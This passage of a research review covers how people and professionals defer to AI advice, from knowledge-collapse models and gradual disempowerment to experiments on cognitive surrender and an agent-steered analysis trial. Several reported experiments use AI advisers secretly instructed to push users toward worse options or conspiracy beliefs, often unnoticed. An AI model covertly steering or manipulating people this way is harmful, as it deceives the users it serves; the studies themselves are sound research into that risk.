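A hospital or regulator could prevent the rise in errors by requiring staff to check every case. This would reduce errors with the new software to 1.5% if checkers still caught 70% of them, but that catch rate is doubtful because people may pay less attention when errors are rare. Making the hospital liable for more of the harm would also work. At a 5% error rate, checking is worthwhile for the hospital once an uncaught error costs it more than about 143.

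Selective checking may be the cheapest remedy. Suppose the software can flag the fifth of cases that contains four fifths of its errors. Checking only those cases costs an average of 1 per case and saves 2.8. Only 2.2% of cases then end in error, fewer than with the old software and full checking. This depends on the software's ability to identify which of its findings are doubtful.

### Dividing work within a science

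The best choice for one researcher can depend on what the others are doing. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community may do better if its members pursue different approaches, even when they all agree on which approach is most promising.

Suppose ten laboratories want to find the structure of a molecule. The favoured method has a 60% chance of success however many laboratories use it, and a rival method has an independent 20% chance. If all ten start with the favoured method and one switches to the rival, the community's chance of success rises from 60% to 68%. But a laboratory that chose the method most likely to work would never switch. Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can help. When all ten use the favoured method, each has only about a 6% chance of getting the credit, so an ambitious laboratory has a good reason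 to try the rival method alone.

This complicates the case for deferring to a reliable machine. If every laboratory asks the same AI system which method is most likely to succeed, and all of them follow its correct answer, the community does worse than it would if some tried other good methods. The laboratories could avoid this while still trusting the system by asking it which good methods too few others are trying. A funding agency could also spread its grants across methods.

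### How good answers could deplete shared knowledge

People who study a problem for their own purposes often produce knowledge that others use later. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model what happens when AI removes much of the reason to study. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge.

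Someone who studies a case learns about that case and also adds a little to the general stock of knowledge. For example, a programmer who fixes a rare fault may post the solution online. The programmer benefits from the fix but gets little from the post, so the contribution to general knowledge is largely a by-product. In the basic model, an AI system supplies only knowledge of the particular case. This improves the decision at hand, but people study less and contribute less to general knowledge.

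General knowledge also goes out of date, for instance as new diseases and treatments appear. The model measures the stock by its precision, X, which is high when people's shared beliefs are likely to be close to the truth. The stock changes from one period to the next according to this equation:

1 / (next period's X) = 1 / (X + L) + D

Here L is the amount that everyone's study adds, and D measures how much the world changes. If X and L are both 10 and D is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.1, so X stays at 10. If AI then permanently halves L to 5, X gradually falls to about 7.8.

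In the model, however, L does not stay at 5. A smaller stock of general knowledge makes knowledge of a particular case less useful, so people study even less and the stock falls further. Whether it stops falling depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for studying. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, which means that a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 34%. Below that threshold, the stock settles at a lower but positive level.

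If they respond more strongly, there is a tipping point. A society that starts with too little general knowledge gradually loses all of it, and once the AI is accurate enough, this happens to every society. Acemoglu and colleagues call this outcome knowledge collapse. Under their assumptions, long-run welfare falls once AI accuracy passes a certain level, whether or not there is a tipping point. Better sharing of what people learn always helps, but the level of AI accuracy that a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people sharing.

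Under the model's best policy for a society with a tipping point, a regulator first suppresses the AI's recommendations for a while, if necessary, so that people rebuild the stock of general knowledge. The regulator then permanently caps the AI's accuracy at the best level by adding random noise to its advice, unless its accuracy is already below that level.

Deliberately making advice worse would have serious drawbacks, and the case for it depends heavily on the assumption that AI creates no general knowledge itself. That assumption no longer holds in mathematics, where AI systems prove new theorems and computers can check the proofs. When the model is extended to allow for such discoveries, the stock of knowledge never reaches zero. More accurate advice on particular cases still reduces the stock if nothing else changes. But AI progress may improve both the advice and the discoveries, and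 then the stock could rise or fall.

*Your LLM needs a grandmother*, a reply to the paper, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. It argues that overlapping generations would change the stability results. Some people teach or do research because they enjoy it or because it is their job, whatever AI can do. If a fixed group of them kept adding to general knowledge, their contribution would enter the equation the same way AI discoveries do and keep the stock of general knowledge above zero. The original paper notes that professional standards, such as a minimum length of medical training, can make effort less responsive.

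Acemoglu and his co-authors cite research finding that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, declined as people turned to generative AI. The decline fits the first step of their argument, but it does not establish that programmers collectively know less, because many of the questions no longer posted may already have had answers on the site. Their paper is theoretical and does not estimate whether the response to weaker incentives is near the critical value of 4.

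*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that pool what people know. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. Like Kitcher's argument, this is a reason for a community not to rely on one source for everything, even a good one.

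### Institutions that need people's work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader, non-mathematical argument about governments, economies and cultures. They argue that these systems serve people's interests partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people's labour and thinking to function. A state that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has reason to educate them and keep their support, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

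If AI takes over this work, the second reason weakens, and deliberate control may weaken with it. Citizens could keep the vote while politicians relied on AI to propose laws, draft them and explain existing law. The politicians would then be much like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, with the right to decide but little real authority.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would be enough to cause this, even if no AI system sought power, because firms and states that insisted on human control would lose ground to those that did not. They also argue that protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government taxed AI profits to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

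The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and can become less responsive to their citizens. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but it is weak evidence about established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it has also kept taxing its citizens, so its history doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing them.

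Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring disempowerment across whole systems, for example by the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Other researchers have looked for disempowerment in individual conversations with chatbots.

Hartzog and Silbey conclude in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". They focus on the shared norms that hold fields such as law, universities and journalism together, and argue that AI harms these institutions when people use it as its makers intended. People lose expertise when they hand skilled tasks to machines. Automated decisions remove the moments when someone might reflect or object. People who turn to machines instead of colleagues have fewer chances to argue, learn from each other and develop a common purpose.

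The second of these harms is easy to recognise in a hospital that stops checking its software. But the conclusion is much stronger than the argument supports, because organisations can use the same software in different ways. A hospital that requires its radiologists to record their own reading before they see the software's marks still gives them a chance to disagree. Hartzog and Silbey also describe an organisation that adapted well. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to preventing birth defects after the polio vaccine succeeded. They would reply that AI erodes the relationships and debate that make such changes possible. Researchers could test that claim by comparing organisations that adopt AI in different ways.

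### Resistance and the speed of change

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the processes that make matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, strike or vote for restrictions well before the predicted losses arrive. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers' fear of a collapse changes what happens to the bank. On this view, the future is likely to involve conflict and sudden reversals rather than a steady decline with little opposition.

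The criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and they argue that economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce each other and make resistance difficult. But they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be compared with those pressures, and their conclusion depends on which is stronger. Resistance also might not return control to the public, because a government could use fear of AI to justify taking more control for itself.

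Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the technology. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal does not imply that its effects will be small. They say institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had produced.

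The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe is gradual by definition, so a slow pace does not by itself contradict it. A slow pace matters because it leaves time to change the rules while institutions still need people. Competition could shorten that time if organisations that adapted quickly took business from the rest, and the two sides disagree about how much competition can speed up the change.

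In medicine, such a reform might change how drugs are tested. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, this delay has a benefit, because a company that needs patients, doctors and reviewers has to persuade them. Simulation could bring treatments to patients years sooner but leave fewer people able to refuse. How much influence people lost would depend on who set the standard for the simulations and whether anyone could still reject the results.

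## Experiments on how the public uses machine answers

### Measuring how far people move towards advice

Economic models have to assume how people respond to a machine's answers. Experiments can observe it, because researchers can decide at random who sees which answer. In the standard design, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise her own. Suppose she guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, a computer suggests 160, and she changes her answer to 130. The weight of advice is the distance she moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

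weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In this example, the weight is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

The best weight depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, she should move halfway towards the computer's estimate when both are equally accurate, and 0.8 of the way when the computer's typical error is half the size of hers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, even when averaging would be more accurate.

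The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. If half the participants adopt the advice and the other half ignore it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway towards the advice. The formula also fails when the advice matches the first estimate, and it doesn't suit choices between separate options. For those, researchers can record the follow rate, the share of decisions in which a person chooses the option the machine recommended, or compare people who had advice with people who had none.

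### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, a tendency called algorithm appreciation. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, cite both findings and note that the second comes from structured tasks. The two findings are compatible, since someone can prefer an algorithm at first and abandon it after it makes a mistake.

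Whether people prefer advice from a human or an AI also depends on the topic. *Me vs. the machine?* (2025) asked 283 people which they would prefer on ten topics. On a scale where 50 meant no preference and 100 a full preference for humans, the average was about 63. Respondents leaned towards AI only for technology and software, and their preference for humans was strongest for dating and relationships. One possible explanation, from *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (2021), is that people welcome an algorithm's advice when a question seems objective and resist it when the question seems a matter of taste.

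Seeing good advice can reduce people's resistance to AI advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), the share of ethical dilemmas on which people preferred the AI's advice rose from 27% to 47% once its quality was evident. The share was 53.7% when they did not know which advice came from AI. But *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, cites research in which evidence of an AI's past success did little to overcome resistance. Reading good advice may persuade people more than hearing that an AI has a good record.

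People can also prefer one adviser to another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but the differences were not statistically significant.

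One possible reason is that the chatbot affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly to make the donation decision, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. The model's suggestions had shifted towards the users' positions at least as much as the users had shifted towards the model's. High trust ratings therefore do not show that an adviser has changed anyone's decision.

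### Right and wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave tested what people do when a chatbot's answer is wrong, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

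In three preregistered experiments, for which the researchers recorded their predictions in advance, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. In the first, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

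The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved in the first and third experiments. The AI columns include puzzles on which people chose not to consult the chatbot.

| Group | No AI | AI had the right answer | AI had a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

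Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about it. Across the three experiments combined, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7%, people rejected its answer and solved the puzzle, which Shaw and Nave counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

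This method uses people's answers to classify how they thought, so it would count someone as having surrendered even if they worked through the puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer themselves and then saw the chatbot agree. Such cases could be common, because people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% alone to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong is a better measure of its influence. People consulted it on about 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so the fall amounts to roughly 27 correct answers lost per 100 consultations. This is a large effect, but much smaller than the 79.8% follow rate suggests.

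The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It barely changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate chatbot can buffer the effects of time pressure. People under the limit did score higher with accurate help than without AI, but in the pooled analysis the limit lowered accuracy by the same average amount, 13.5 percentage points, in both conditions.

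In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

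Participants still did worse with a wrong chatbot than with none, by 18.7 points in the group with payment and feedback and 11.7 points in the other group. The gap was larger in the first group because payment and feedback improved unaided performance more than they improved resistance to bad advice. The comparison is rough, since each person solved only one puzzle without AI. The experiment also combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which of them helped.

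### Giving up the option of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people say so when they don't know an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

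In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

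| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with AI gave far fewer correct answers than those without it. If they had used it only when they had no idea, the two groups would have given about the same number, so some participants must have dropped answers they knew or could have worked out. Participants with AI were also much more confident. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

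Money made people more careful. They asked the AI for help less often, and those with access to it gave more correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken money's effect on people's willingness to decline, but found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments. Where money did make people more willing to decline, the effect was similar with and without AI.

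The remaining errors still cost participants money. In the third experiment, people playing for money without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, which comes to an average loss of about 3 cents over six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong and lost about 36 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with the usual finding that people move only a third of the way towards advice. The comparison is only suggestive because their participants never wrote down a first answer. People may defend an estimate they have committed to, and they may give advice more weight when they know little about a subject. An experiment that asked for a first answer to the same film questions would show how much of the difference comes from the AI.

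### Advisers with a hidden aim

AI advisers can also be designed to mislead people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers. One was designed to help the user. Another was designed to secretly steer the user towards a worse option, and the third had the same design but was also given a list of established manipulation tactics. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend. They rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

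The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the experiment in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the hidden aim was a score that gave the adviser 100 points if the user ended up with the target option, 50 for another inferior option and nothing for the best one. The misaligned advisers raised users' odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. The largest shift was 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems.

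The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported that people chose unfavourable options "about five to eight times more often". This confuses odds with frequency. If 30% of people would choose badly anyway, multiplying the odds by five raises that share to 68%, a little more than double.

Most participants did not seem to notice. For purchases, 97.5% of those with the honest adviser called it helpful, as did 86.8% of those with the plain misaligned adviser and 78.9% of those whose misaligned adviser also had the manipulation tactics. A possible ulterior motive was mentioned, unprompted, by 13.2% of the plain misaligned group and 28.9% of the tactics group. The tactics made more people suspicious but did not reliably increase the effect, so a company would not need expertise in manipulation to influence its customers this way.

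The decisions were hypothetical, and the advisers had profiles of the participants' personalities, which an ordinary chatbot might lack. The researchers also decided which option was best, which is easy to defend when one of the products does not exist but harder to defend for a quarrel between friends. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, points out that research on overreliance usually assumes a known right answer. No group talked to a human with the same hidden aim, so the experiment does not show whether people resist a biased machine less than they would resist a persuasive shop assistant.

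The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) announced an experiment in which 3,700 people considered fictional savings plans. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that they chose between two funds tracking the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome and so was clearly better. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

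False advice doesn't always have a lasting effect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and participants rated those that promoted the theory as more informative than those that argued against it. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Instructing the model to give only accurate information also made it much less able to promote conspiracies, and this safeguard doesn't depend on users spotting the deception.

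### A mistake or a sensible habit

Giving people wrong answers is a good way to isolate deference to a machine. If the answers were right, researchers could not easily tell whether someone had accepted the machine's answer or worked it out. But the method cannot show whether people are better or worse off overall with the machine, because that depends on how often the machine is right.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment allows a rough estimate if we assume that people would respond to right and wrong answers as they did there, however reliable the chatbot was.

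| How often the AI is right | Accuracy of people with AI | Accuracy of people alone | Accuracy of AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41% | 46% | 25% |
| 50% | 51% | 46% | 50% |
| 75% | 61% | 46% | 75% |
| 90% | 67% | 46% | 90% |

People benefit from access to the AI if it is right more than about 36% of the time. The chatbot they used was right on half the puzzles, so participants did slightly better with it than without it. If it were right 90% of the time, they would lose far more by not consulting it than by following its errors. The threshold is higher for people who are trying hard. In the third experiment, which offered payment and feedback, the chatbot would have needed to be right about 53% of the time to help.

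Participants also had little opportunity to learn that the chatbot was unreliable. Suppose a participant arrives with experience equivalent to 20 earlier answers, 18 of them right. In the experiment she sees six more, three right and three wrong. The chatbot has now been right in 21 of 26 answers, or 81%, still above the 64% that motivated participants achieved alone. By the track-record argument for deference, she has good reason to keep trusting it on questions she cannot check.

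Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can even be optimal when the machine is statistically superior. Their puzzles still provide some evidence that surrendering was a mistake, because many of the wrong answers were easy to check. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, adding 10 cents to $1.10 shows that the ball does not cost 10 cents, however good the chatbot's record is. Participants who were paid and told their results caught about twice as many errors, so many of the others probably could have caught more. Whether they should have depends on what the effort was worth to them, and people have little reason to spend more time on an unpaid puzzle.

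The film questions are different because they test memory, and thinking harder does not help someone who cannot remember the colour of a turtle. Declining to answer makes sense only for someone who doubts the AI, and participants had no particular reason to doubt it. Nobody told them which model they were using. Marcoccia and colleagues also put the questions to three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. Participants may have trusted the AI out of a habit that works with the chatbots they normally use. If the AI had been right, the fall in "I don't know" would have meant that more people knew the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested a usually reliable AI.

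The evidence on confidence is also mixed. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people working alone rated their confidence at 65% and got 46% of the puzzles right, so they were already overconfident by about 19 points. With AI, the gap was about 26 points. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time and their confidence had stayed the same, the gap would have been only about 10 points. In the film experiment, people without AI were about as confident as they were accurate, while those with AI were confident in answers that were mostly wrong because they trusted an unusually bad source as if it were an ordinary one.

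The term "cognitive surrender" therefore fits skipping a check that is quick and worth making, but it is misleading when applied to relying on a source that has usually been right, even when that source is wrong. An experiment could separate the two by giving different groups an AI that is right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time, with enough questions and feedback for people to learn the rate. Sensible users would reject more answers from the worst system than from the best, and would mostly check the answers that are easiest to verify. If participants followed wrong answers equally often in every group, their reliance on the AI would be much harder to defend.

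## Experiments with professionals

Unlike people who solve puzzles for 20 cents each, professionals have training to draw on and a reputation to protect, so one might expect them to rely less on AI. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Many of those decisions are judgement calls, on which the evidence supports more than one defensible answer. Researchers cannot count errors on such decisions, so they need another way to find out whether the expert or the agent is making them.

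### Five judgement calls and a coin

In a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen and colleagues asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions, to advise a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service, which about 40% of its members had joined, and had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. The board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3–4%. The analysts worked for roughly an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article in the German trade publication KIberblick.

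Each analyst had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with both options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how much farms changed after joining with how much the others changed | Compare members with non-members directly, adjusting for other differences |
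| Farms covered | Only farms that enrolled | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |
| Recommendation | Roll the service out | Discontinue it |

The board had not defined productivity. A farm that harvests more by buying extra fertiliser improves its yield per hectare, but perhaps not its yield per dollar. A Chinese account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), reports that each analytical choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

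A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision by each analyst. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not alter the data, and switch if the data clearly supported the other option. None of the analysts knew or guessed that the agent had been assigned a side.

### Measuring influence without a right answer

The coin flip separates the agent's influence from preferences it shares with the analysts. Analysts might often agree with an ordinary agent only because both prefer the more sensible option. If 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare whatever the agent said, then 80% agree with an agent that favours it and 20% agree with an agent that favours the alternative. With half the analysts in each group, the follow rate is 50%. The rate is always 50% for an agent without influence, however popular one of the options is.

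The effect of the lean is the difference between the two groups:

effect = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

When the groups are the same size, the follow rate is the average of the first share and of one minus the second, which gives a simple conversion:

effect = 2 × follow rate − 1

On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, so the effect was 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points. If nobody picked an option just to contradict the agent, its lean determined about 72% of these decisions. In the remaining 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice either way, and the agent's randomly assigned lean matched that choice half the time, which accounts for the other 14 points of the 86%.

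Fifty people are enough for a result this large. Even if each analyst's four decisions count as one observation, the margin of error runs from about 76% to 96%, well above 50%.

The method measures influence but doesn't show whether the influence did any harm. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who let the agent choose between them made no mistake. The problem arises when many analysts use the same agent. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A client who commissioned reports from ten consultancies might then receive ten that agreed, and take the agreement as confirmation when it came largely from one model's defaults. Kitcher's laboratories face a similar problem, because they do worse as a group when they all follow the same good advice.

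### From four choices to a recommendation

The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend rolling out the service when their agent favoured it. If the lean had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), slightly above the customary 5% limit. With so few people, the result is consistent with anything from no effect to one of around 30 points. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the lean led analysts to recommend a policy that did not fit their own estimate. The share who did so rose by 23 points, which again could be chance (p = 0.110).

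But the recommendation depends heavily on the estimate, and the estimate depends on the four earlier choices. Knowing only which way those four choices leaned was enough to correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

This analysis was exploratory, and how strong the 82% is as evidence depends on how the prediction worked. Four coin flips have sixteen possible combinations, with about three analysts in each. A rule that picked the most common recommendation in each combination after seeing the results would get nearly three quarters of the recommendations right even if the agent's leans had no effect. An 82% success rate from a rule set beforehand, based on the estimate each combination produces, would be much stronger evidence. Either way, the agent's leans plausibly affected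 the recommendations, because the analysts usually adopted its choices and those choices moved the estimate. A board that checked only whether its analyst had resisted the agent's final advice would miss most of this influence.

### Changed minds and empty ones

An analyst who follows the agent may have abandoned a view or never had one. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. On 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Much of the agent's influence probably came from supplying a view when the analyst had none.

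Cases where the analyst had already taken a side are better evidence that the agent can displace a professional's judgement. Analysts in these cases switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7% when it agreed, even though the agent's position was chosen at random.

Their later accounts seldom showed this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

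The analysts may not have been hiding anything. Someone who finds an argument convincing has good reason to give it as a justification, wherever it came from. But a reader cannot tell from a well-argued paragraph whether the analyst weighed both options or heard the case for only one. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

Professionals gave unreliable accounts of such influence long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties from listings whose prices the researchers had altered. The estate agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience, but their valuations moved towards the false price as much as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the estate agents denied it.

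The Greenfields trial had no group in which a person argued for a randomly chosen side, so it cannot show whether the AI was more persuasive than a person would have been. An analyst might be just as ready to follow a confident colleague.

### How far the trial carries

The agent in the trial was instructed to favour one option, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An ordinary agent may be less one-sided, although the 91% figure suggests that it would still have consistent preferences. The data were synthetic, and no real farm depended on the result. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. An agronomist who had worked with the cooperative for years would probably have firmer views on whether it was shorter of land or money.

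The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registering late weakens the safeguard against choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. This matters little for the 86%, a simple count that no reasonable change of method would bring near 50%, but it would matter more for a borderline result like the effect on the recommendation.

Another 11 analysts did the task without the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of their analyses (6 of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% (3 of 50) of those done with the agent. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The analysts without the agent also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65.

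But the coin decided only which side the agent took. 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen to work without AI, and people who make that choice may differ in skill, habits or patience. This self-selection is getting harder to avoid. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more programmers decline to join studies in which they might have to work without AI. METR, the AI evaluator behind that work, now considers its own newer comparison unreliable, partly for this reason.

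Even so, the agent quite likely prevented some coding errors, since current agents are good at code. If so, it made the analyses sounder while also taking over the choices within them. A manager who reviewed the work for errors would see the improvement but not that the agent had made those choices.

### Doctors and other decisions with a right answer

When a decision has a right answer, researchers can test whether a professional working with a machine does better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, tended to show gains.

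The same analysis found that combining people and AI helped when the people were better at the task and hurt when the AI was better. This makes sense, because people who are worse than the AI at a task are also likely to be poor at spotting its errors, and so at knowing when to override it. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so more professionals are now in that position. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) still describes many studies in which people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone, and gives as one reason that people misjudge when to rely on the AI.

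The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI software outperformed two thirds of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overrode the software when its confidence was high, and often deferred to it over their own better judgement when its confidence was low. A hospital that recorded only their override rate could miss both errors, because too many overrides in some cases can offset too few in others.

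Later trials with language models have found clearer benefits. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors had to decide how to manage each patient, which had no single right answer, so their responses were scored with a guide written by experts. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, which suggests that the doctors added little to the model on these cases. On a ward, doctors would also have to examine the patient and gather the information that the written cases supplied.

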